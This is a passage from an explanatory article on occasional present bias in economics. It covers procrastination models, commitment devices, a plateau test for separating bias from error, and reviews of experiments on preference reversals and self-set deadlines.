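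These self-imposed deadlines can disappear if the person underestimates p. If the true p is 0.9 but the person believes it is 0.8, they postpone on every biased day and wait nine days on average, like someone fully naive. If they believe it is 0.95, they act at least every seventh day. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) also finds a sharp difference between people who overestimate their bias and people who underestimate it, in a general model of tasks with many steps, although that model keeps the bias constant.

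### Tasks with many routes

*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014), by Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren, introduced this general model, the task graph. Its nodes are stages of progress between a start and a goal, and each link from one node to another takes some effort. The person chooses the route that seems to take the least effort, follows only its first link, and then reconsiders.

*The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017) gives an example of a runner who trains for two weeks before a race. An easy workout takes 1 unit of effort in either week, while a hard one takes 3 in the first week and 9 in the second. The race takes 13 units after two easy workouts, 1 after two hard ones, and 16 after one of each. The best plan is two hard workouts, for a total effort of 13. A naive runner with a constant β of 0.49 chooses the easy workout both times, for a total of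 15. With a β of 0.51, the runner starts with the hard workout but switches to the easy one in the second week, for a total of 20.

Occasional bias can cause the same costly switch. If β is 0.49 with probability p and otherwise 1, the expected cost is 13 + 9p − 7p². For any p between 2/7 and 1, this is more than 15, the cost for a runner who is always biased. At p = 0.5, it is 15.75. The always-biased runner sticks to the easy workouts, and when switching is costly, avoiding a switch can matter more than starting on the best course.

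Gravin and colleagues apply their bias factor b, drawn independently each day, to the cost of the next link in the task graph. If w is that cost and d′ is the lowest cost of finishing afterwards, the person chooses the link with the lowest bw + d′. They then divide the expected cost of the route the person takes by the cost of the cheapest route. In the task whose cheapest route costs 6, this ratio is 6.43/6 = 1.07 at p = 0.3 and 15/6 = 2.5 at p = 0.9.

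Their homework example, where the effort required doubles every day, has a much worse ratio. The student is biased on two days out of three, so the chance that the homework is still undone falls by a third each day. Because the effort doubles, the product of the two grows by a third each day. With ten days to finish, the student's expected effort is about 26 times the minimum, although they usually finish within two days. About half of this comes from the 2.6% chance of leaving the homework until the tenth day, when it takes 512 times as much effort as on the first.

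### The worst possible task

To find out how high the ratio can go, Gravin and colleagues treat postponement as a purchase. Let d be the cheapest remaining cost today. Choosing the link with the lowest bw + d′ is the same as choosing the one with the highest

b(1 − w/d) − d′/d.

A person deciding how much of the task to do today makes the same calculation as a buyer who values an item at b and is offered a share 1 − w/d of it for a price of d′/d. The item is relief from today's effort, and the price is the size of the remaining task tomorrow relative to its size today. The designer of the worst task is therefore like a seller who doesn't know what the buyer will pay. Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that such a seller does best with a single take-it-or-leave-it price. So the worst task, like the homework, offers a daily choice between finishing at once and doing nothing while the required effort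 grows.

How fast the ratio can grow depends on a number z, the highest revenue the seller could expect:

z = max over b of [b × probability that the bias factor exceeds b].

With occasional bias, a biased person will postpone as long as the cost grows by a factor of less than 1/β. The seller charges just under that and makes a sale with probability p, so z = p/β. When p is below β, the ratio stays bounded however many days the task lasts. For p = 0.3 and β = 0.5, the general bound of 1/(1 − z) is 2.5, and the worst case for this two-valued bias is 1.75. When p equals β, the ratio can grow in proportion to the number of days, and when p is above β, it can grow exponentially. At p = 0.9, the ratio can reach about 220 in ten days.

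Frequent unbiased days are not enough to prevent this if the bias is sometimes extreme. Gravin and colleagues describe a person who is unbiased half the time but whose b occasionally reaches 100. Here z is 5, so the worst-case ratio grows fivefold with each extra day. Persistent bias is also dangerous, even if the person is biased on only 30% of days overall. If a biased day follows another with probability 0.8, the expected cost of a task whose cost nearly doubles each day grows by a factor of about 1.6 for every day a biased episode continues.

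Few real tasks double in cost every day, and Gravin and colleagues show that milder ones have much lower ratios. If the remaining cost never exceeds its starting value, the ratio is at most the number of days. Their example is a marathon runner who gains a level of fitness with each training session and loses one whenever she sleeps in. If she is biased on two days out of three, she loses fitness faster than she gains it and keeps training with little benefit. If she were biased on only 30% of days, she would gain 0.4 levels a day on average and soon be fit.

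If no choice can increase the remaining cost, occasional unbiased days are enough to keep the ratio bounded. Suppose skis cost 1 to buy and 0.2 to rent for a weekend. A skier who always has b = 3 rents them for all 30 weekends of a season and pays 6. A skier who is unbiased a third of the time buys them on the first unbiased weekend and pays about 1.4 on average. Gravin and colleagues' theorem implies that the ratio is at most 1/(1 − p) in any task of this kind when bias is occasional.

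All these results are for naive people, and Gravin and colleagues leave sophisticated ones as an open question.

### Saving under random temptation

Saving is a harder problem because each day's spending choice affects how much is left for later. In *Hyperbolic Discounting with Random Gratification*, Piguillem and Shi (2025) prove that a quasi-hyperbolic saver who faces random shocks to temptation solves the same problem as a saver without present bias who gives the wrong weights to future shocks.

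A simple case helps to explain why. Suppose β is constant, but a random factor θ multiplies each day's enjoyment of spending, as a party might. A sophisticated person with wealth x chooses spending c to maximise

θu(c) + βδW(x′),

where x′ is the wealth left for tomorrow and W(x′) is its value by their long-run preferences. Call the maximum V(x, θ). A slight increase in θ raises V at the rate u(c), so the slope of V shows how much enjoyment the person gets from spending. This makes it possible to write W in terms of V alone. If F is the cumulative distribution of θ and f its density, averaging over θ and integrating by parts gives

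βW(x) = ∫ V(x, θ) dG(θ), with G(θ) = F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ).

The person therefore maximises θu(c) + δ∫V(x′, θ′)dG(θ′). The factor β now enters only through the weights G, not as extra discounting. Since G is never below F, it puts more weight on weak temptations than F does. Suppose β = 0.5 and the probability that θ exceeds y is 1/y^1.5 for any y above 1. The equivalent saver then puts 75% of the weight on the weakest temptation and spreads the other 25% according to the true probabilities. They save little because they expect to have little use for the money later.

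This also shows when commitment has no value. Each V is the value of the best available option, so removing an option can lower V but never raise it. If no weight is negative, removing an option can't raise the weighted average of the Vs either. Piguillem and Shi conclude that when the weights form a probability distribution, the person can be seen as an optimist, commitment devices have no value, and the model has a single solution in which spending doesn't jump as wealth changes. When some weights are negative, the person's present and future selves are in conflict, but the solution is still unique if the conflict is limited.

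Whether commitment is valuable depends on how large the tempting rewards tend to be. Take a person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 who will choose tomorrow between an immediate reward of unknown size and 10 units the day after. They will take any immediate reward above 5. Judged in advance, they should take it only if it is above 10, so taking a reward between 5 and 10 is a mistake. If the immediate reward exceeds y with probability 1/y^1.5, the rewards they take average 15, which is more than the 10 they would get by waiting, so they want to keep the option of taking it. If the probability is 1/y³, the average falls to 7.5, and they would give up some reward to have the option removed.

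In occasional bias, the person's long-run preferences do not reflect the attraction of the immediate reward on biased days. In the 6-or-10 example, they never regret losing the option of taking the 6, and if sophisticated they would pay to have it removed. No set of positive weights could produce that preference, so the result that commitment is worthless does not apply to them.

Mistaken optimism can also produce behaviour that looks like present bias. *Bedtime Inconsistency* (Shrader, 2018) considers people who underestimate how many unexpected demands on their time will come up. Their choices about when to make an effort look just like those of people with a constant β, but the two groups should respond differently when told how inconsistent they have been. Optimists should change their plans without necessarily wanting to restrict their later choices, whereas people with present bias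 should stick to the same choices and want more commitment. Shrader's experiment uses this difference to separate the two explanations.

### What a sophisticated person would pay to be bound

A sophisticated person will choose on Tuesday between 6 at once and 10 on Wednesday. On Monday, if unbiased, they value that choice at 3.33p less than they would if the 6 were unavailable, so they would pay up to 3.33p, an amount proportional to p, to have the 6 removed. For the task that costs 6, being bound to do it on the first day saves the expected cost of delay, p/(1 − p), which rises more and more steeply as p increases.

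| p | Most they would pay to remove the 6 | Most they would pay, the day before, to be bound to do the task | Cost of delay to a naive person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.66 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.99 | Up to 5.1, depending on their own deadline | 9.00 |

A naive person would pay nothing to be bound in any of these cases. For the task, naive and sophisticated people have the same amount to gain from being bound if p is no higher than 5/6. Above that, sophisticated people's own deadlines limit their losses, so naive people have more to gain from being bound, even though they see no need for it.

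The table assumes that the person is unbiased when they give up immediate enjoyment in exchange for commitment. On a biased day, they would give up only half as much, since the benefits of commitment all come later. They would still agree to give up the full amount if they could do so the next day.

Binding also has a drawback when circumstances may change. Suppose there is a chance e of an emergency on Tuesday that makes the immediate reward worth 20 instead of 6. A person who could not take it would then lose about 10 units, valued on Monday. At p = 0.3, binding is worthwhile only if e is below about 9%, whereas someone who is always biased should accept it up to 25%. A binding rule applies every day but prevents a mistake only on biased days, so a sensible person will accept less rigidity when the bias is rarer.

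A required notice period is a milder form of commitment. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* studies an asset whose owner must begin a sale one period before receiving the money. In the 6-or-10 example, a day's notice would make the 6 arrive on the same day as the 10, so the person would choose the 10 even on a biased day.

Fees can help people who wouldn't bind themselves. In Albers and Kraft's training example, a fee of 0.5 for switching to the easy workout keeps the runner with a β of 0.51 on the hard workout, and the runner never has to pay it. Fees that must work for every possible sequence of β may require a larger reward at the finish than fees designed for one known, constant β. Albers and Kraft show that the reward need never be more than 1 + (highest β/lowest β) times as large, which is three times when β varies between 0.5 and 1. Designing the best fees for a varying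 β is very hard in general, but an efficient method exists when β can sometimes be 1. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) instead studies removing distracting tasks or adding shortcuts for a person with one fixed β.

*Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) reports a field experiment that found little demand for commitment. Few borrowers chose a structured repayment schedule, although structure also benefited those who would not have chosen it. The survey evidence doesn't support widespread naivety, which would explain both findings. Borrowers' measured present bias didn't predict who chose structure. The benefit to non-choosers varied with measured bias in the opposite direction from what naivety would produce, but that difference was not statistically significant.

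The survey classed borrowers as present-biased if they were more impatient about immediate delays than about later ones. Besides its known limitations, this measure can miss borrowers whose bias comes and goes. If they are biased on 30% of days, about 70% of them will answer the survey on an unbiased day and appear to have no present bias.

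## Collecting choices that can reveal the bias

A survey on a single day shows, at most, whether someone is biased that day. An observer has to offer the same person the same choice on many days to learn how often the bias is active, and also has to vary the reward for waiting to learn how strong it is.

### The plateau test

Suppose the observer offers 6 units of enjoyment now or L units tomorrow and picks a new L each day. On an unbiased day, the person values the later reward at 0.95L and takes the 6 if L is below 6/0.95, or about 6.3. On a biased day, they value it at 0.475L and take the 6 if L is below 6/0.475, or about 12.6. So they always take the 6 when L is below 6.3, take it on 30% of days when L is between 6.3 and 12.6, and never take it when L is above 12.6. A graph of how often they take the 6 against L therefore has a plateau at 30% in the middle range.

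The height of the plateau is p. Its lower edge is 6/δ and its upper edge is 6/(βδ), so the observer can work out δ from the lower edge and β by dividing the lower edge by the upper. A constant bias produces no plateau; with β = 0.85, for example, the share drops from 100% to 0 at L = 7.4.

Two of the rival models produce exactly the same plateau. In both, the discount factor is 0.95 with probability 0.7 and 0.475 with probability 0.3, but one model draws a new factor for each period and the other applies a single draw to every delay. To distinguish these models from occasional bias, the observer has to postpone both rewards by a day and ask for a binding choice between 6 tomorrow and L the day after.

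With occasional bias, β now multiplies both rewards and cancels out. The person compares 6 with 0.95L on both biased and unbiased days, so the share drops once, at 6.3. With a new factor each period, only today's factor cancels out, and the person uses the average of tomorrow's possible factors, 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.475 = 0.8075. The share drops once, at 6/0.8075, or 7.4. With one factor for every delay, postponing both rewards doesn't affect the choice, so the plateau is the same as before.

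| | 6 now or L tomorrow | 6 tomorrow or L the day after |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional bias | Plateau at 30% from 6.3 to 12.6 | Single drop at 6.3 |
| New factor each period, consistent preferences | Plateau at 30% from 6.3 to 12.6 | Single drop at 7.4 |
| One random factor for every delay | Plateau at 30% from 6.3 to 12.6 | Plateau at 30% from 6.3 to 12.6 |
| Constant β = 0.85 | Single drop at 7.4 | Single drop at 6.3 |

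If people never made random errors, a single postponed choice between 6 and 7 would distinguish the three random models. A person with occasional bias would never take the 6, a person with a new factor each period would always take it, and a person with a single factor for all delays would take it 30% of the time.

Asking each person once can't show whether 30% of people are always biased or everyone is biased on 30% of days, but asking them twice can. If L is 10, 42% of people with a fleeting bias will change their answer (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), whereas people with a stable bias will not. The two occasions need to be far enough apart, because with the five-day episodes described earlier, only 12% of people would change their answer from one day to the next, compared with 38% after a week and almost 42% after two weeks. Fortnightly questions are therefore good for measuring p, but daily questions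 are needed to measure how long episodes last.

### What random errors do to the plateau

Softmax errors round off the edges of the plateau. At α = 5 the plateau is still easy to see, because the person takes the 6 on 30% of days at both L = 8 and L = 10, but at α = 1 it becomes a slope.

| L | 6 now or L tomorrow: the three random models | 6 now or L tomorrow: constant β = 0.97, α = 0.34 | Postponed: occasional bias | Postponed: new factor each period | Postponed: one random factor |
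|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93% | 69% | 84% | 89% | 89% |
| 6.3 | 64% | 52% | 50% | 67% | 59% |
| 8 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 41% | 35% |
| 10 | 25% | 25% | 7% | 17% | 22% |
| 12.6 | 15% | 13% | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| 16 | 5% | 5% | <1% | 1% | 10% |

An observer who offered only later rewards between 8 and 16 could easily conclude that this person has almost no bias and makes many errors, because a constant β of 0.97 with α = 0.34 fits those choices almost perfectly. The mistake shows up at L = 4, where waiting is a bad idea for anyone. The person with a fleeting bias waits on only 7% of days, but the constant model predicts 31%. It therefore helps to include some choices that look too easy. The simplest is between 6 now and 4 now, where discounting plays no part. People get it wrong 12% of the time at α = 1 and 34% of the time at α = 0.34.

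Errors also make the test with 6 and 7 less decisive. At α = 1, the three random models predict that the person takes the postponed 6 in 37%, 57% and 48% of cases, compared with 0%, 100% and 30% without errors. Distinguishing occasional bias from one random factor would then take about 160 choices (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level). At L = 10, about 35 choices would be enough.

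### When the reward itself changes

Suppose the person has no present bias, but on 30% of days there is a party that makes the immediate reward worth 12 instead of 6. On those days they take it when 0.95L is below 12, which means L is below 12.6. On other days they take it when L is below 6.3. So without making any mistakes, they take the immediate reward 30% of the time when L is between 6.3 and 12.6, which is the same plateau as before.

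The postponed choice gives a different result if they don't know whether there will be a party tomorrow. The immediate reward is then worth 7.8 on average, so the share drops at 7.8/0.95, or 8.2, rather than at 6.3. This assumes that the later reward is worth the same with or without a party. If everything, including the later reward, mattered half as much on party days, those days would count for less in the advance choice, and the share would drop at 7.4. The less party days matter, the closer the drop moves to 6.3, the value expected under occasional bias.

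In *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2021) consider a person who ranks some options in advance and ranks them again after learning more about their needs or mood. The options lie on a scale, such as how much to spend, and the person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. They prove that if an observer knows just these rankings, the only pattern that rules out time consistency is one where the person prefers one of two options in advance and always prefers the other when the time comes. Someone who plans to wait but takes the 6 on 30% of days doesn't fit this pattern.

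They apply the result to a well-known experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, in which 49% of people chose a healthy snack a week ahead but only 17% chose one when the snack arrived. Suppose a person usually prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit, but on 20% of occasions feels so full that they prefer the healthy one by 5. In advance, the healthy snack is better by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 units, so a consistent person plans to have it and changes their mind 80% of the time. If 35% of people are like this and the rest have the same tastes but already know how they will feel, 48% plan to eat the healthy snack, 20% eat it, and no one switches from the unhealthy snack to the healthy one.

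Offering more options doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, a person plans to divide a budget evenly between two periods. When the first period arrives, the person spends either 5/7 or 1/3 of the budget, with equal probability, so the ratio of spending now to spending later is either 2.5 or 0.5. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be how much the person values spending in each period, with an average of 1. If enjoyment is logarithmic in spending, the ratio equals θ₁/(βθ₂).

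If the person has just learned θ₁ and has learned nothing new about θ₂, the average ratio of 1.5 must equal 1/β, so β is 2/3. If they knew θ₁ all along and have just learned θ₂, the same choices imply a β of 1.2, which would be a bias towards the future. If they learn both at once and a high θ₁ tends to come with a low θ₂, β can be exactly 1.

Strack and Taubinsky also consider an observer who attributes every difference between choices to a difference in β. In the 6-or-10 example, that observer would infer a β of 1 on 70% of days and 0.5 on the rest. But if the value of both rewards can change from day to day, the person's true β could be constant at any value from 0.5 to 1.

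Strack and Taubinsky propose measuring the strength of each preference in something whose value doesn't change with the person's state, such as money that arrives much later. A consistent person's willingness to pay in advance must equal the average of what they would pay on the day. Suppose someone would give up $1 of later money in advance to get the healthy snack. On the day, they would pay $5 for it 20% of the time and $1 to avoid it 80% of the time. The average is only $0.20, so their preferences are inconsistent. In the plateau test, with a later reward of this kind, a consistent person's drop would come at the weighted average of the two edges, 0.7 × 6.3 + 0.3 × 12.6 = 8.2, and a drop at 6.3 would be evidence of bias. Strack and Taubinsky think that the work experiments run by Augenblick, by Augenblick and Rabin, and by Fedyk plausibly meet these conditions.

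Strack and Taubinsky also point out that if people differed only in stable ways, each person would revise their plans in the same way every time. In recent experiments, stable differences between people explain only a small part of the variation in revisions. Strack and Taubinsky take this as a sign that changing tastes or new information play a large role, but a bias that comes and goes would produce the same instability.

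### What a price for commitment adds

People may break plans because their tastes change, but changing tastes give them no reason to pay to restrict their later choices. Strack and Taubinsky therefore accept that choosing a costly commitment contradicts time consistency. But the choice alone doesn't reveal how strong the bias is, and counting the people who commit can overstate or understate how common inconsistency is.

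The price is more useful if the observer already knows the plateau. On an unbiased Monday, a person would pay up to 3.33 units times the probability that they expect to give in on Tuesday. If the plateau is at 30% but they would pay only 0.5 units to have the 6 removed, they expect to give in 15% of the time. The observer can therefore measure the person's actual bias from the plateau and their expected bias from the price. Someone who would pay nothing may be unbiased or completely naive, and the observer can tell which only from the plateau.

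### What everyday records leave open

Records of when people file their taxes or finish their homework are much cheaper to collect than repeated choices. In *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2019) ask how much an observer could learn from such records under ideal conditions. The observer knows the exact probability that a person completes a task on each day before a deadline. The observer can't see the costs and benefits of doing the task, but these are drawn independently each day from the same distribution.

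They prove that the observer learns nothing about β. If the probability of completing the task never falls as the deadline approaches, some distribution of costs and benefits will explain that pattern for any β and δ, whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive. This is because an unbiased person may also wait for a more convenient day, like the person with few free afternoons in the earlier example.

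Researchers usually deal with this by assuming a particular distribution of costs, but Heidhues and Strack show that the assumption can determine the answer. In their example, the person is unbiased and the daily payoffs follow a uniform distribution. An observer who knows the correct mean, variance and δ, but assumes a normal, log-normal, extreme-value or logistic distribution, estimates a β between 0.561 and 0.819. Some of these models fit so well that the observer would struggle to notice the mistake with realistic data.

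It helps to ask people each day what they would pay to keep the option of doing the task later. For an unbiased person who is waiting for a better day, that option should lose value quickly near the deadline, because few days remain. The value falls more slowly for a present-biased person. In the same example, five days of these prices are of little use, but 20 days are enough to estimate β closely if the observer knows that δ is 1. This result applies to sophisticated people with a constant β. If β varied, the observer would also have to estimate how often the bias occurs and would presumably need more data.

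Economists also estimate discounting from records of repeated decisions, such as purchases or medical check-ups. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that if the rewards are unknown, every pair of β and δ can fit such records equally well. An observer can narrow the possibilities by comparing two situations with the same immediate payoff but different future prospects. For example, news that a price will rise next week may give a shopper more reason to buy today without changing how much they would enjoy the product today. Two such comparisons usually leave only a finite number of possible pairs for a sophisticated person with a constant bias.

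Even then, the data determine the product βδ much more precisely than either factor, because β and δ affect these choices in nearly the same way. The plateau test separates them because bias doesn't affect the choice when both rewards are in the future. Abbring and colleagues likewise recommend designing studies around preference reversals or people's willingness to restrict their own choices.

### Why money is a poor stand-in for enjoyment

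Most experimenters offer money because it is easy to deliver and everyone wants it. But people with savings don't have to wait for a payment before they spend. In the plateau test, they would wait for any later payment larger than $6 plus interest, so they would show no plateau however strong their bias is. Conversely, someone who has no savings or credit and faces an urgent bill on 30% of days may produce a plateau without any bias.

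Distrust of the experimenter can also look like present bias. A person who thinks there is a 60% chance of receiving tomorrow's 10 units values them at 0.6 × 9.5 = 5.7 and takes the 6 today. The same person chooses the 10 if both payments are in the future and equally uncertain.

People don't enjoy money the moment they receive it, so delayed money works well as Strack and Taubinsky's measure but badly as a temptation.

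In *Four days later in Cincinnati*, Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) tested whether people become less patient about money as a payment date approaches. In their first experiment, 128 people chose between pairs of payments, such as £20 soon or £21 a week later. They answered on four consecutive Tuesdays, so they faced some of the same pairs both in advance and when the earlier payment was due within a day. In the second experiment, 201 people chose between a $20 Amazon gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 one in five weeks. Three weeks later, they had an unexpected chance to change their minds, and the researchers arranged to send out the $20 certificates within an hour.

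If people were present-biased about these rewards, most changes of mind should have been towards the earlier reward, but changes were equally common in both directions. Read and colleagues compare this result with three earlier studies. George Ainslie and Varda Haendel offered patients in a substance-abuse programme 25% more money for waiting three days, Serdar Sayman and Ayse Öncüler offered money to business students, and Read and van Leeuwen offered snacks.

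| Study | Reward | Changes towards the immediate or tempting option | Changes away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and colleagues, four Tuesdays | Small payments | 44 | 42 |
| Read and colleagues, gift certificates | Gift certificates | 19 | 20 |
| Ainslie and Haendel | Money | 26 | 4 |
| Sayman and Öncüler | Money | 29 | 66 |
| Read and van Leeuwen | Snacks | 70 | 5 |

The first experiment is evidence against a frequent bias about small payments. Waiting paid only about 5% more, so anyone with a β of 0.5 on the day should have taken the earlier payment. If people had that β on 30% of days, at least 30% of those who had chosen to wait should have switched to the earlier payment. Only 19% did, and 29% of those who had chosen the earlier payment switched to waiting.

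The two money studies by other researchers contradict each other. Read and colleagues suspect that participants influenced one another, because people in both groups were in daily contact. The patients may also have taken their first choices less seriously if they realised they could change them later.

In the snack study, 99 of 200 people planned to eat fruit and 70 of those switched to junk food. Changing appetite explains some of this, because hungry people were less likely to choose fruit. But among the 50 people who were full on both occasions, 23 switched to junk food and only one switched to fruit. Each person had only one chance to switch, so the experiment can't show whether the same people would give in every time.

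The contrast between snacks and certificates suggests that immediate enjoyment matters, but Read and colleagues propose that the sight or smell of food, rather than its closeness in time, may create the craving. An experimenter could test this by putting the snacks on the table during the advance choice as well. If present bias is the cause, people should still plan to eat fruit next week, whereas a craving set off by the food itself might change their plans too.

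Some changes of mind are simply responses to new information. In the gift-certificate experiment, one woman switched to the earlier certificate because she remembered her husband's birthday, and another because she had resigned from her job and felt short of money. Read and colleagues also discuss a study of women who planned to give birth without anaesthesia and changed their minds in labour. People often cite the study as an example of hyperbolic discounting, but almost all the women who changed their minds were first-time mothers, who may not have known how painful labour would be.

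### How soon "now" ends

An experimenter may miss the bias altogether if the "immediate" reward arrives too late, and the experiments that Laibson and Maxted cite place the cutoff only somewhere between minutes and days. In their first experiment, Read and colleagues delivered the reward after about a day, and in their second, after less than an hour. They found no bias in either, but the rewards were gift certificates, which are a weak test because people can seldom enjoy them immediately.

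The observer can use the plateau test to measure how long the present lasts by delaying the 6 by a few hours and offering L a day after that. Let S be the share of the earlier reward's extra weight that remains after the delay. On a biased day, that reward has a weight of 0.5 + 0.5S instead of 1, so the upper edge of the plateau moves to 6.3 × (1 + S). If S halves every two hours, the edge falls from 12.6 with no delay to 9.5 after two hours, 7.9 after four and 6.7 after eight. The plateau narrows, but its height stays at 30%. If the present instead ends abruptly after, say, three hours, the plateau keeps its full width for delays shorter than that and disappears for longer ones.

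Unpleasant work suits this test because the experimenter controls when people do it, and it is usually clear when they feel the unpleasantness. People also can't save up effort the way they can save money.

### Seven surveys in twelve weeks

*Remote Experiments in Trust and Time* (Wiegand, 2026) describes a University of Oregon study that measured the same people's patience unusually often. Wiegand ran it with Michael Kuhn and Steven Holloway. Every two weeks for twelve weeks, students chose between tickets for an earlier prize draw and tickets for a later one. Of the 153 students who started, 79 completed all seven surveys.

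Each ticket gave a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning $300. The later draw always came with 242 tickets, and the students said how many tickets for the earlier draw they would accept instead. On average, they said about 231. A standard analysis of the 79 students' choices gives a constant β of about 0.97, and a β below 1 for 89% of the students.

However, patience also declined during the study. The students valued a draw two weeks away at 96.9% of an immediate one in the first survey but only 94.1% in the last. A general loss of patience can look like present bias. Suppose a person has no present bias, but their δ falls from 0.95 on Monday to 0.55 on Tuesday, perhaps because exams are approaching. On Monday, they plan to wait for 10 units on Wednesday rather than take 6 on Tuesday. On Tuesday, the 10 units are worth only 5.5 to them, so they take the 6. An observer can distinguish this from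 present bias by also asking on Tuesday whether the person prefers 6 units on Wednesday or 10 on Thursday. Someone who has become less patient chooses the 6 again, whereas someone who is present-biased chooses the 10.

Wiegand's team made both kinds of comparison. Within a single survey, the students were not significantly more impatient about immediate draws than about postponed ones. But when they faced a choice they had made two weeks earlier, they were significantly less patient than before. The team calculates that changes in patience over time explain 72% of the inconsistency between planned and later choices.

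If bias is occasional and p stays constant, the pattern would be different. In the 6-or-10 example, a person making a postponed choice always chooses to wait. If they also make an immediate choice on the same day and another when the postponed rewards come due, each immediate choice has a 30% chance of being biased, so the postponed choice should differ from each of them by the same amount on average.

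| Which of the three choices differ | Occasional bias, 6-or-10 example | Oregon students |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 63% |
| Only the earlier immediate choice | 21% | 8% |
| Only the later immediate choice | 21% | 14% |
| Only the postponed choice | 9% | 7% |
| All three differ from one another | 0% | 7% |

In the Oregon figures, answers within six tickets of each other count as the same and differences in both directions are included, so only the general pattern is comparable. The later immediate choice is the one that differs from the other two almost twice as often as the earlier one, which fits a gradual loss of patience better than an equal chance of bias each time. But a single set of three choices can't classify anyone, because in the example a person with occasional bias looks like the textbook case of someone who is always present-biased only 9% of the time, and looks perfectly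 consistent nearly half the time.

The stakes were also tiny. The 242 tickets were worth 73 cents on average, so a typical student gave up about 3 cents' worth of tickets to enter the earlier draw. Differences this small may reflect boredom with the surveys as much as changes in patience, and Wiegand himself thinks the decline may have come from repeating the choices. But Holloway (2024), in *Essays on Human Behavior*, reports that the students accurately perceived how their patience was changing, which would be surprising if their answers were only noise.

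### Deadlines that people set for themselves

Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, studied real effort outside the laboratory. They paid students to alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 words, which usually took less than an hour. One group of 81 students had a week to do a single list for $20, and another group of 197 had two weeks to do three lists for $15 each. Some students could set themselves earlier, binding deadlines.

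With a single list, 31% of students took up the offer to set a deadline. With three lists, between 33% and 62% set one for the first list, depending on the session. But the deadlines didn't help them finish. With three lists, students who could set deadlines completed 37% of the work, compared with 47% for those who had only the final deadline. With one list, the rates were 57% and 46%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

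Bisin and Hyndman then used survey answers to predict which students would set a deadline and classified those students, about 42%, as present-biased. These students delayed more than the others when they had one list but not when they had three. Bisin and Hyndman's explanation is that repeated tasks prompt people to develop their own methods of self-control. If so, an estimate of p from a single task won't apply to a series of similar tasks.

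This interpretation assumes that wanting a deadline is a sign of bias, which Heidhues and Strack's results call into question. They prove that if the burden of doing a task varies independently from day to day around the same average, a person with a constant β never wants an earlier deadline, however biased they are. In Bisin and Hyndman's model, the burden can persist from one day to the next, so an earlier deadline can make sense. But the students who set deadlines also had more small assignments and spent more time socialising, so some of them may simply have wanted to finish before a busy week.

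A fleeting bias is unlikely to explain most of the unfinished work. If students are biased on 30% of days and do the task on their first unbiased day, they have a 0.02% chance of missing a one-week deadline when bias is independent from day to day, or 8% when it comes in five-day episodes. Yet 54% of students with one list and no earlier deadline failed to complete it. Bisin and Hyndman note that many students started close to a deadline, made mistakes and ran out of time, and that those who gave up on one list rarely attempted the next.

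## Estimating preferences and bias together

An observer who has recorded a person's repeated choices wants to know how much the person values each reward and how often present bias affects the person's choices. The observer has to estimate the two together, because someone who often takes the smaller reward may be biased or may not value the larger one much.

Suppose a person has chosen many times between 6 units of enjoyment now and another reward tomorrow. The observer doesn't know the later reward's value, L, which is really 10. To estimate it, they need the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed choices under a given model. With occasional bias and softmax errors, the probability of taking the 6 is

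P(now) = p·σ(α(6 − βδL)) + (1 − p)·σ(α(6 − δL)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The term with β covers biased days, and the other term covers unbiased days. Suppose p = 0.3, β = 0.5, δ = 0.95 and α = 2. On a biased day, the person values the later reward at 4.75, so they take the immediate 6 with probability σ(2.5), or 0.924. On an unbiased day, they value it at 9.5, so the probability falls to σ(−7), or 0.0009. Overall, P(now) = 0.3 × 0.924 + 0.7 × 0.0009 = 0.278.

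### One set of choices, four estimates

To estimate L, the observer finds the value that makes P(now) equal the observed share. The estimate depends heavily on what they assume about bias, even if they know α and δ exactly. The last column of the table allows for chance variation, since the share in 100 choices could easily fall anywhere between 19% and 37%.

| Assumption about bias | Estimate of L | Plausible range after 100 choices |
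|---|---|---|
| No bias | 6.8 | 6.6 to 7.1 |
| Constant β = 0.85 (the average) | 8.0 | 7.8 to 8.3 |
| Constant β = 0.5 | 13.6 | 13.2 to 14.2 |
| β = 0.5 on 30% of days | 10 | 7.5 to 12.1 |

Only the correct model recovers the value of 10, but it also gives by far the widest range. Under the wrong models, a share of 28% implies that the person is almost indifferent between the two rewards, so a small change in L would change the share a lot. Under the correct model, the share is close to 28% because bias is active on 30% of days, and it would hardly change if L were 9 or 11. A narrow range is therefore not evidence that the observer has the right model.

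The choices would be more informative if the immediate reward were 9.5. The person would then be indifferent on unbiased days, and 100 choices would narrow the correct model's range to between 9.7 and 10.3. The observer can't know in advance that 9.5 is the best amount to offer, but they can adjust each offer based on earlier answers. Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues (2026), in *TESTBED*, present software for designing experiments this way.

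### Which choices were biased

We can use the same numbers to calculate the probability that bias was active during a particular choice. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a "now" choice was biased is the part of P(now) that comes from biased choices divided by all of P(now), or 0.2772/0.2779, which is about 0.998. For a "later" choice, it is 0.3 × 0.076 divided by 0.722, or about 0.03.

These probabilities depend on the other parameters. If α were 1, they would be 0.92 and 0.09. If α were 2 but the later reward were worth only 7, a third of the "now" choices would be errors made on unbiased days.

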